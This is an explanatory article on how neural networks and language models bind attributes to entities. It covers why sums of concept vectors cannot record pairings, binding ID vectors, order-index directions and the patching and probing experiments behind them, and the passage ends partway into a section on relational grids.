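# How Neural Networks Bind Attributes to Entities, and Whether Adding Vectors Can Explain It

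## What is the binding problem, and why does adding concept vectors not solve it?

The binding problem is how a system that represents things by their features keeps track of which features belong to the same thing. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A viewer who can tell the pictures apart must have some record of which colour goes with which shape, as well as of the colours and shapes themselves. *Binding* means recording which attribute (red, blue) belongs to which entity (the square, the circle) or, in a sentence, which participant fills which role.

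Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, hold information as vectors, which are lists of numbers. According to one popular account, a network has a vector for each concept it knows and represents a scene or a sentence by adding up the vectors of the concepts in it. If this were literally true, the two pictures would have the same representation.

### Two scenes, one sum

Give each of the four concepts its own unit vector:

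- red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- square = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The red square and blue circle then add up to red + square + blue + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1). The blue square and red circle add up to the same vector, because they involve the same four concepts. A code that adds one vector per concept, regardless of which concepts belong together, is a *sum over concepts*. It works well for a single object because each coloured shape has its own vector. A red square alone, for example, gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and no other single coloured shape does. With two objects, the sum may not determine which colour belongs to which shape.

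Better vectors do not help. Suppose a scene contains entities e₁, …, eₙ with attributes a₁, …, aₙ, and write v(x) for the vector of concept x. The sum over concepts is

h = [v(e₁) + … + v(eₙ)] + [v(a₁) + … + v(aₙ)].

Swapping attributes between entities only reorders the terms in the right-hand bracket, and addition ignores order, so h stays the same. This is true regardless of the vectors' lengths, the angles between them, or how the network learned them. Because the two scenes produce the same vector, no later computation on that vector can recover the pairing. With five entities and five different attributes, all 120 possible pairings produce the same vector.

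Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the hypothesis as a weighted sum, in which each concept's vector has a coefficient for how strongly the concept is present. Such a sum could distinguish the two scenes, but only if the weights themselves encoded the binding. For example, if the weight on "red" went up whenever red belonged to the square, the two scenes would have different sums, but the weight would then depend on which object was red as well as on how strongly red was present.

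The same problem arises with sentences. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum, and that similar cases are common in arithmetic (4 − 7 and 7 − 4), logic and computer code. Zhang and McCoy use the task of reversing a list in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). The lists 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum of number vectors but different correct outputs.

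The missing information can be measured exactly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, distinguish a scene's feature code, which lists the features present, from its object code, which lists the combinations present. The object code determines the feature code, since a scene with a red square must contain something red, but the feature code does not determine the object code. The stricter version of their binding measure is the information that a representation carries about the object code beyond what the feature code gives. The two pictures above have the same feature code, so if they are the only possibilities and are equally likely, one bit is left open, and a sum of concept vectors supplies none of it.

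### From Rosenblatt's four neurons to the superposition catastrophe

Von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* retells an example of the binding problem given in 1961 by Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network. A visual system has four neurons. One fires for a triangle anywhere, one for a square anywhere, one for any object in the upper half of the visual field and one for any object in the lower half. An output neuron is meant to signal a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons fire together. If a triangle appears in the upper half and a square in the lower half, all four neurons fire, and the output neuron wrongly signals a square in the upper half.

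The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named this fusion of several objects into one indistinct whole the *superposition catastrophe*. He rejected dedicating a neuron to each combination as a general solution, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons. He proposed instead that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony. But attempts to find synchrony binding features in this way have failed, according to Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues (2018) in *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision*.

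Psychologists studied binding through human errors and reaction times. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) had six people search displays of up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so that only its combination of colour and shape distinguished it, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested about 60 milliseconds per letter. When a single feature identified the target (a blue letter, or an S), each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on displays that contained the target. Treisman and Gelade concluded that the visual system registers features in parallel and that focused attention then joins them, one location at a time. They argued that without attention, features may recombine wrongly into "illusory conjunctions", such as a blue O when the display held a red O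 and a blue X.

Researchers dispute how much these errors reveal about binding. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that most of the documented cases involve closely spaced items and may come from crowding, the ordinary interference between neighbouring shapes. Such errors have appeared even with displays that lasted 15 seconds, so a lack of time to attend is unlikely to explain them. For errors between distant items, they propose a revised account of what attention does, based on their own experiments. The logical point about sums would hold even if people never made binding errors.

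Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) applied this literature to machine learning in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They illustrate the superposition catastrophe with a red apple and a green pear. If the features for red, green, apple and pear are all active at once, they could equally represent a green apple and a red pear. A network can avoid this by learning separate features for each object, such as one "red" for the first and another for the second. Greff and colleagues object that the objects then lack a common format. Nothing in the representation marks the two "reds" as the same colour, which makes it difficult to compare objects or apply what the network learned about one to another. They also argued that the binding problem was why the networks of the time failed to generalise as people do. Language models now routinely answer questions about who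 has what, so they must have access to the pairing in some form.

### Where a language model could keep the pairing

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and "activation" below means the residual stream at one token and one layer. By the middle layers, the activation at "red" can therefore hold much more than the word "red", including information from other tokens.

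*Attention* is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. (It shares a name with Treisman's attention, but it is a different thing.) From each activation the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the layer compares its query with the keys of the tokens it can see, which in most language models are token i itself and those before it. The weight on token j is

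wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the visible tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer then takes the average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, transforms it with one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at token i. A query that closely matches one key and no other amounts to a lookup: the layer finds the matching token and copies what its value holds.

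A transformer that reads "the square is red, the circle is blue" has a separate vector at each token, so it does not have to fit everything into one. The swap argument applies to any single activation that must carry both pairs, not to the whole row of activations. But separate tokens are not enough to bind each colour to its shape. Suppose the text continues "What colour is the square?" and a layer has to retrieve the answer. If the activation at "red" recorded only that the word is "red", and the activation at "blue" only that it is "blue", a query for the colour of the square would match neither key better than the other. Something must connect the colour to its shape, whether position in the text, a trace of the neighbouring word, or some mark that the two share.

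### Reading an activation and intervening on it

Researchers look for such connections with two main tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from an activation h. A *linear probe* uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates and outputs "yes" when w · h + b is above zero, where the vector w and the number b are learned. In the four-coordinate code above, w = (1, 0, 0, 0) with b = −0.5 detects red perfectly. A probe for "the square is red" could use w = (1, 0, 1, 0) with b = −1.5. This is Rosenblatt's output neuron with colour in place of height. It is right for every single-object scene but wrongly outputs "yes" for the blue square and red circle.

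A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. The experimenter trains the probe separately from the model, and the model's later layers may ignore the direction it finds. The probe may also be detecting something else that correlates with the property. If the red thing always comes first in the training texts, a probe for "the square is red" can score perfectly by detecting whether the square comes first.

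Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical case in which a vector can detect a concept but may not control it well. A layer multiplies the previous activation by a matrix A and adds the result to the current one, so a direction v for toxic content also appears as Av. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt might find only Av, and subtracting Av to make the model's text less toxic could leave the more influential v in place.

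A linear probe's failure is no more conclusive than its success, because the probe may have been trained to detect the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned to play Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent.

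*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, directly tests whether the model uses information in an activation. Experimenters run the model on "The square is red, the circle is blue. What colour is the square?" and again on the same text with the colours swapped. They then rerun the first text, replacing the activation at one token and layer with the one from the swapped run. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the output depends on something in that activation. Because the whole activation is replaced, the result shows where the relevant information is but little about its format. To test a format, experimenters replace only the part of the activation that lies along a particular direction, or add a vector they have constructed, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

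### Three meanings of "linear"

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions and that an activation is roughly the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the phrase in machine learning. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they sort the ways authors use it into eight types. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

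Much of the debate is about whether models represent individual concepts as straight directions. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Binding is a separate problem, because the swap argument would hold even if every concept had its own straight direction.

The weakest claim is that a property *can be read linearly*, meaning that some linear probe predicts it well. This claim concerns one property at a time, which can itself be a fact about binding, such as "the square is red". It leaves open how the rest of the activation is put together. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) add in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that a successful probe does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one could change the property. Such results can also depend on the inputs. In their study of 46 image models, the step from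 "two" to "three" had a detectable direction within every kind of image tested (handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots, spheres), but a direction from one kind carried over to another in only 47 percent of comparisons.

A much stronger claim is that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. A linear probe can recover each concept from this sum if the vectors are linearly independent, but no probe, linear or not, can recover which attributes belong to which entities.

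The remaining claim is that an activation is a *sum over pairs*, with one vector for each combination of entity and attribute. In the example, that takes four new unit vectors:

- red square = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue square = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- red circle = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- blue circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The red square and blue circle now add up to (1, 0, 0, 1), and the blue square and red circle to (0, 1, 1, 0). The code is still a plain sum, but it gives the two scenes different vectors. A linear probe can read "the square is red" from the first coordinate and "something is red" from the first and third together. This depends on the pair vectors containing something that the separate parts do not. If the vector for "red square" were just red + square, the sum over pairs would again be a sum over concepts.

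Even with a sum over pairs, a linear probe may not be able to read the fact we care about. Suppose a model records only which shape and which color the text mentions first, using two numbers. The number s is +1 if the square comes first and −1 if the circle does, and c is +1 if red comes first and −1 if blue does.

| Text | s | c | Is the square red? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The square is red, the circle is blue | +1 | +1 | yes |
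| The circle is blue, the square is red | −1 | −1 | yes |
| The square is blue, the circle is red | +1 | −1 | no |
| The circle is red, the square is blue | −1 | +1 | no |

This activation is the sum of two vectors, one pairing "first shape" with its content and the other pairing "first colour" with its content. Together they determine the whole scene. But no straight line separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, because the two "yes" cases sit at opposite corners of a square in the plane and the two "no" cases sit at the other corners. A probe that multiplies s by c gets every case right. Someone who tried only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the activation does not record the colour of the square in the scene.

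Giving every pair of entity and attribute its own vector requires many more vectors. With 1,000 entities and 1,000 attributes, a sum over concepts needs 2,000 vectors and a sum over pairs needs a million. Fitting them into the space is less of a problem than learning them, because a space of many dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions. If the pairs' vectors are unrelated, "red square" has no more in common with "red circle" than with "blue circle", and a network that wasn't trained on any purple squares has no vector for one. McCoy and colleagues consider such a code for language, with separate concepts for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, and doubt that language models use it, because it would need so many concepts. Von der Malsburg made much the same objection to using one neuron per combination. A network could avoid learning a separate vector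 for each pair by computing it from the vectors of its parts, as tensor products do, or by leaving the entity and the attribute at their own tokens and adding matching marks, known as binding ID vectors, to both.

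## Do language models tag an entity and its attribute with a shared vector?

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model gives each entity-attribute pair in a text an abstract *binding ID*, which it records in the activations of both the entity and the attribute. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and then Bob in the capital of Thailand, Alice and France would get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand would get ID 1. The first pair would get ID 0 regardless of the person or country. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with the same ID as Bob.

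Most of their experiments use texts like this one, from a task they named CAPITALS. Every name and country is a single token. The prompt continues with a question ("Which city does Bob live in?") and the beginning of an answer ("Bob lives in the city of"), so the model has to find the right country and recall its capital. The main model was LLaMA-30b, which Meta released in 2023 with about 30 billion parameters.

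### What the activation at "France" holds

Suppose a second text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Peru". Activation patching can replace the first text's activations at "France" with the second text's activations at "Peru" in every layer, leaving the first text's other activations unchanged. If the activations at "Peru" encoded that Carol lives there, the model would no longer have a country to match with Alice. If they encoded only "Peru, label 0", the model should now answer that Alice lives in Lima.

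In LLaMA-30b, Alice moves to Lima. When the question was about the first person, the model gave a high probability to the capital of the transplanted country, and its answer about the second person did not change. Transplanting a name worked as well. When Feng and Steinhardt transplanted both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person, while a question about the old one produced roughly equal probabilities for all the capitals. They call this property *factorizability*. (The token after a name turned out to carry the label too, so they always moved the two tokens together.)

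The model might still connect Alice with the first country by their positions in the text. LLaMA makes this easy to test because it uses *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate the queries and keys in each layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position enters the model only through these rotations, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without editing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two names step by step until they had swapped, and then did the same with the countries. The model's answers did not switch, as they would have if it had used apparent position to pair names with countries.

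Swapping the names' positions made almost no difference, but swapping the countries' positions slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, since rotary embeddings tend to weaken attention to distant tokens. To correct for it, they take each answer's log probability and subtract the median for answers in the same position in the text. All of their accuracies below include this correction.

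The experiment shows that the lookup hardly depends on the tokens' apparent positions when the question is asked. It doesn't show where the labels come from. In every CAPITALS text, the pair with label 0 is also mentioned first, and Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) point out in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that label and order of mention are interchangeable in such texts.

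### Swapping tags by addition

Nothing so far requires the label to be a vector. Feng and Steinhardt's further hypothesis is that it is one, and that the model simply adds it to the content. For pair number k,

- entity activation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- attribute activation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the content ("Alice", "France"), and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the *binding ID vectors*, or tags. The equations apply to all the layers at a token together. An entity and its attribute share the number k, but b_E(k) and b_A(k) may be different vectors, so a "shared tag" is a matched pair of tags.

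No experiment of this kind can isolate a tag completely. If we add some fixed vector to every f_A(a) and subtract it from every b_A(k), all the activations stay the same. The difference between two tags has no such ambiguity. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it by averaging over 500 samples. Because the countries come from the same list whether they appear first or second, the content cancels:

mean at second country − mean at first country
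= [mean of f_A + b_A(1)] − [mean of f_A + b_A(0)]
= b_A(1) − b_A(0).

Adding this difference, Δ_A, at "France" turns f_A(France) + b_A(0) into f_A(France) + b_A(1), which gives France the tag that matches Bob's. Subtracting Δ_A at "Thailand" gives Thailand the tag that matches Alice's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris. Swapping the tags on the two names instead should have the same effect. Swapping both sets should restore the original answers, because Alice and France then both have label 1.

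The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy on texts with two pairs, always scored against the original text.

| Question about | No change | Attribute tags swapped | Entity tags swapped | Both swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length, added in the same places, left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00. The score compares only the two cities that could be right, so a model that could no longer match people to cities would get about 0.5. An accuracy near zero means the model consistently ranks the other person's city higher. The recovery in the last column is especially hard to explain otherwise, since two interventions that each did nonspecific damage would be unlikely to repair each other.

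Swapping the tags also affects longer inferences. In a harder version of the task, the text places Elizabeth in the capital city of France, and the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan". The model has to name the colour that Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping either set of tags lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, so the model chose the other person's colour about as often as it had previously chosen the right one. With both sets swapped, the scores were 0.71 and 0.77.

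Averaging would miss a third term in the activation at a country, g(a, k), if that term depended on the particular combination of country and label and averaged to zero over the countries. The estimate Δ_A would be the same with or without it. After a swap, "France" would have the tag for label 1 but keep g(France, 0). In CAPITALS, any such term was evidently too weak to change a choice between two cities, but it may still exist and could matter more when the model has to choose among more candidates.

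The model can also use tags that it would not have produced itself. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the smaller LLaMA-13b. They used texts with three pairs to estimate the differences between the first pair's tags and those of the second and third pairs. In a text with two pairs, they then subtracted the difference between the two pairs' tags from the second pair, which left both pairs with the same tags and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a mixture of the two estimated differences to each pair, keeping one pair's mixture fixed while varying the other's over a grid.

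Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two mixtures were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for mixtures with negative coefficients, which lie outside the triangle formed by the three original tags. The usable tags therefore seem to fill a continuous region, in which two tags work if they are far enough apart.

### Other tasks and a case of direct binding

If the tags are independent of content, tags from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the tags of the three pairs in CAPITALS texts, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added differences estimated from other tasks.

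| Source of the tag differences | Typical text | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | The square is red. | 0.71 |
| BIOS | About Alice: (a short biography) | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
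| Nothing added | | 0.30 |

The PARALLEL text lists all the names before any of the countries, so the result there shows that the tags connecting Alice with France can't just mark words as being in the same clause. The question in SHAPES is which shape is red, so the colour serves as the entity and the shape as the attribute, the reverse of the usual roles.

Results were much worse on BIOS, probably because its attributes are biographies, typically a sentence long, from which the model has to infer an occupation. Information about the attribute is spread over many tokens, so a vector estimated at one of them is a poor substitute for a tag. In a separate test on BIOS, replacing the activations at a name worked as it had in CAPITALS, but replacing those at the first token of a biography did not. Most of what people write about each other is more like BIOS than CAPITALS in this respect, and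 the experiments provide little evidence about how a model tags an attribute that takes a whole sentence to describe.

Feng and Steinhardt also compared models of different sizes from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. In texts with three pairs, they gave the first entity the second's tag, the second the third's, and the third the first's. The answers followed the tags more reliably in larger models. Every sufficiently large model in both families showed the effect, which suggests that the tags are not an accident of one training run.

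They extended the test to statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". The model had to name a person, a country or a hobby when given the other two. Across all six arrangements, accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 when only one set of tags was swapped, and at least 0.99 when both were. But each test used two statements that shared one part (two people from Italy, for example), so the model only had to match the other two. A text that puts a Carol and a Samuel in each of two countries would be a harder test, because neither the name nor the country alone would identify the statement.

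Feng and Steinhardt got a different result with multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed two options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review that the model had to classify by replying with a letter. LLaMA-30b could not do this with the options placed before the review, so they used Tulu-13b, a model trained further to follow instructions. They ran it on a second prompt with the letters swapped ("A: Negative", "C: Positive") and copied activations from the ends of the option lines into its run on the first prompt. Copying only the activations at the last token of each option word and the whitespace after it switched almost all the answers.

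If the model used binding IDs, this should have had no effect. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so its content and binding ID are the same in both, and the activations should be interchangeable. Since they are not, they must contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. Direct binding needs no tag, because the activation at "Negative" holds only one pair. Even a plain sum of "negative" and "C" is unambiguous when "positive" and "A" are in a different activation.

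It is unclear why a model would tag countries but bind option letters directly. Word order alone does not explain the difference. A token can copy only from earlier tokens, but the name comes before the country in CAPITALS just as the letter comes before the option word, so the model could have copied "Alice" to "France" in the same way. The evidence for direct binding is also more limited than the evidence for tags, since it comes from one task and one model.

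### Why the tags need separate tokens

In the additive equations, each activation is the sum of a content vector and a tag. This may seem to contradict the argument that no sum of concept vectors can record a pairing. In a simple example, each colour has three coordinates: one for red, one for blue and one for the tag, which is 0 for label 0 and 1 for label 1.

| Text | Activation at "red" | Activation at "blue" | Sum |
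| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The square is red, the circle is blue | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| The square is blue, the circle is red | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The activations at "square" (label 0) and "circle" (label 1) are the same in both texts. The activation at "red" differs, and its tag matches the square's in one text and the circle's in the other. The row of activations therefore records the pairing, but the sum of the two colours' activations does not.

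This holds for any number of pairs and any choice of vectors. The sum of all the tagged items is

[f_E(e₁) + … + f_E(eₙ)] + [f_A(a₁) + … + f_A(aₙ)] + [all the entity tags] + [all the attribute tags].

Swapping two attributes only reorders the terms in the second bracket, so the sum stays the same. Once the vectors are added together, nothing connects a tag to its content. If the model *multiplied* each content vector by something that depended on its tag, the two texts would give different sums, which is how tensor products avoid the problem.

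So the swap argument fails against additive tags only because each tagged item has its own activation. The model must also keep the items separate when it uses them, since the pairing would be lost if attention gave "red" and "blue" equal weight. The model can attach tags by addition, but looking up an item by its tag requires attention weights that depend on how well the tag in the query matches the tag in each key, and computing that match means multiplying one vector by the other.

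The same limit applies to a linear probe, even one that reads the activations at "square" and "red" side by side. The square is red when the two labels match, and a weighted sum can't detect a match, as in the earlier example of a code for which shape and which colour come first. Wattenberg and Viégas give ID vectors as an example of relational information that researchers might miss by looking for vectors with a recognisable meaning. A direction that stands for "label 0" has no such meaning, and you can't tell the square's colour from it alone.

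A network can keep tagged items apart without storing them at separate tokens. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual items were arbitrary tokens, paired anew in each sequence. They averaged the final-token activations separately for sequences that asked about the first pair and sequences that asked about the second, then used the difference between the averages to change the label the network used to find the answer. They estimated the vectors on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. In a transformer, the answer flipped to the other attribute 100 percent of the time, so the label did not depend on which entities the network had to track.

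The flip rate was also 100 percent in a plain feed-forward network with no attention. That network receives the token vectors laid end to end as one long vector, so each token starts out in its own coordinates. Its layers can then mix the coordinates, and Li and Webb leave open how it carries out the lookup. The mechanism also depended on the training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the transformer's flip rate was 23 percent.

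### Tests in newer models

Feng and Steinhardt's evidence comes from models released by 2023 and mostly from short, fixed templates with two or three pairs. Models also use other mechanisms for longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that with 20 groups of items, lookup by a group's place in the list explained only about 20 percent of a model's behaviour for groups in the middle. Averaged differences still have some influence in lists of intermediate length. Dai and colleagues used them to shift Llama 2's answers among seven boxes.

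The closest later counterpart to the swap experiment gave mixed results. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), Oh and Demberg used texts about three boxes and their contents. Each text was followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes and a question about one of them. They identified *attention heads* (units within a layer that each compute their own queries, keys and values) that direct the model to the right box or object. Then they averaged these heads' queries and keys for each label over 100 prompts, and added the differences between these averages to change the label in the queries, in the keys, or in both. The table shows how often this moved the heads' strongest attention from the original label to the new one.

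| Model | Random vectors | Queries changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Only Gemma 2 clearly shows the pattern that matching tags would produce, in which changing either the queries or the keys has an effect but changing both has almost none. In Gemma 3, the effects are barely larger than those of random vectors. In the two Llama models, changing the queries does nothing, and changing both does not cancel the effect of changing the keys. Partial effects are unsurprising because Oh and Demberg changed only one group of heads and left every other route through the model intact. They also note that averaged differences may underestimate the mechanism if the model encodes binding nonlinearly.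 But the lack of cancellation in the Llama models is harder to explain if these heads simply compare tags.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much the averages leave out. Each prompt listed four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and asked about one of them. Zhou took the difference between the activation at the end of the prompt when the question was about one fact and when it was about another, then averaged this difference over many lists. Adding the averaged difference to the activation for a new list, with new names and contents, should make the model answer as if the question had been about the other fact.

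This produced the intended answer in 84.1 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01 percent. Zhou's test was stricter than Feng and Steinhardt's. It used four candidates instead of two, required the model's complete answer to be right, and changed a single activation in one layer, whereas Feng and Steinhardt had changed every layer at the names or countries.

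Zhou also repeated the intervention using the new list's own difference instead of the average. This reproduces exactly the activation the model would have had if the question had been about the other fact, and the model gave the intended answer in 96.9, 96.4 and 91.9 percent of cases. The choice of token and layer therefore can't explain the average's lower scores. In Llama, the average worked less than half as often as the list's own difference, so much of what the model uses there varies from list to list. Some of that variation could be interaction between label and content that averaging hides.

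## What do the tags encode, and how are they arranged in space?

Because the pair with label 0 always comes first in a CAPITALS text, its tag could encode order of mention or position in the text, or it could be an arbitrary mark that only distinguishes the pair from the others. Swapping the tags of two pairs doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because they all predict the same answers. The arrangement of many tags is more informative. Arbitrary marks could lie anywhere as long as they were far enough apart, but a code for order would probably place the tag for "second" between those for "first" and "third".

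### A direction for order of mention

Dai and colleagues (2024) used texts that listed seven object-box pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activation at the queried box's letter in this last phrase across 1,000 texts, then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It uses no information about which box came first, yet in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first direction sorted the boxes by *order index*, their rank in order of mention.

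To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues also moved the activation along it. They took questions about the first box and changed the activation x at layer 8 to

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv),

where B projects onto the leading directions, v is one step along the order direction, β is the number of steps and α is a scaling factor. In one text, the boxes contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model's answers about the first box were as follows.

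| Steps | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answer moves down the list, but it repeats the map and skips the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute the repeat and the skip to the width of the clusters. Each rank covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within the same range or jump past the next one. This fits the earlier finding that the model confuses tags that are close together.

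Averaged over many texts, each object's *logit* (the score that the model converts into a probability) rose as the steps approached that object's rank and then fell. After three steps, the object in the fourth box was the most common answer. However, the steps were far from controlling the answer completely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues judge that order of mention alone reproduced the model's behaviour poorly in texts with seven pairs.

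Dai and colleagues found the same kind of direction in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Float-7B, a model trained further on computer code. The logits shifted about twice as much in Float-7B as in Llama 2, which they suggest may partly explain why Float-7B is better at tracking what is in each box. But they used a larger scaling factor for Float-7B (5 instead of 3), so the comparison is weak evidence about how the models differ. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as a common finding that language models rely on order codes that don't depend on content.

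The direction seems to encode order even when the text doesn't relate the things it lists. When Dai and colleagues replaced "the apple is in Box E" with phrases that mention an apple and, somewhere else, a Box E, the coordinates of objects and boxes along the direction remained strongly correlated. The model can use rank for binding because texts usually mention an entity and its attribute together.

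### Token position and order index

The importance of order in these results may seem to conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that changing the apparent positions of names or countries barely affected the answers.

A token's position is its place in the sequence, such as 14th. The model computes the order index from the text and stores it in the activation. Feng and Steinhardt changed the tokens' apparent positions but kept the activations, including any order index stored in them. Dai and colleagues changed the stored index and kept the positions the same. Both results follow if the model uses the stored index to find the answer. Neither experiment tests how the model computes the index.

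To separate token position from rank, Dai and colleagues first put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which shifts every position but no rank. The coordinate along the order direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler and a high correlation with rank. They also repeated a fixed sentence so that boxes with different ranks stood at the same token position, and the activations still lined up by rank.

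In the third test, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that the positions where the other pairs had been now held only interjections. One step along the direction still moved the answer towards the second object, whereas a step that meant "a few tokens later" would have pointed to an "ah".

Zhou tested the same distinction in newer models, using the averaged difference vectors described earlier, which make a model answer about a different fact in a list. He lengthened some facts with filler so that order of mention and distance from the question predicted different answers. The models chose the answer predicted by order more often than the one predicted by distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, 59 in Gemma-3-4B and 28 in Llama-3.1-8B.

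The rank is the position of the fact, not of the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, Zhou compared the activation at the end of the prompt with the average activations for each rank. It was closer to the average for the fact's rank than for the name's rank in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in both Gemma and Llama. Difference vectors meant to move the answer to another fact produced the intended answer in 65.3 percent of cases in Qwen, 34.0 percent in Gemma and 12.1 percent in Llama when they started from the fact's rank, and never when they started from the name's rank.

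### A grid of entities and relations

A single rank is enough when every entity has one attribute. If Sean was born in one city and lives in another, the model must also keep track of the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied stories with three entities and four relations, which gives twelve attributes per story. They used five domains (cities, countries, jobs, objects and personal relationships) with 1,000 stories each, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from tables of facts. They labelled every attribute with two numbers, an entity index and a relation index. Part of one story gives this grid:

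| | Born in (1) | Lives in (2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sean (1) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose (2) | Austin | Berlin |

Berlin, for example, has the label (2, 2). To find where a model encodes these labels, Dai and colleagues applied *partial least squares* (PLS) to the activations at the attribute tokens. PLS finds a direction w among the activations h and a direction c among the labels y that maximize the covariance between w · h and c · y. PCA, by contrast, ignores the labels and finds the directions in which the activations vary most. After finding each component, PLS removes what that component explains and searches for the next one. It then predicts the labels with a weighted sum of the components.

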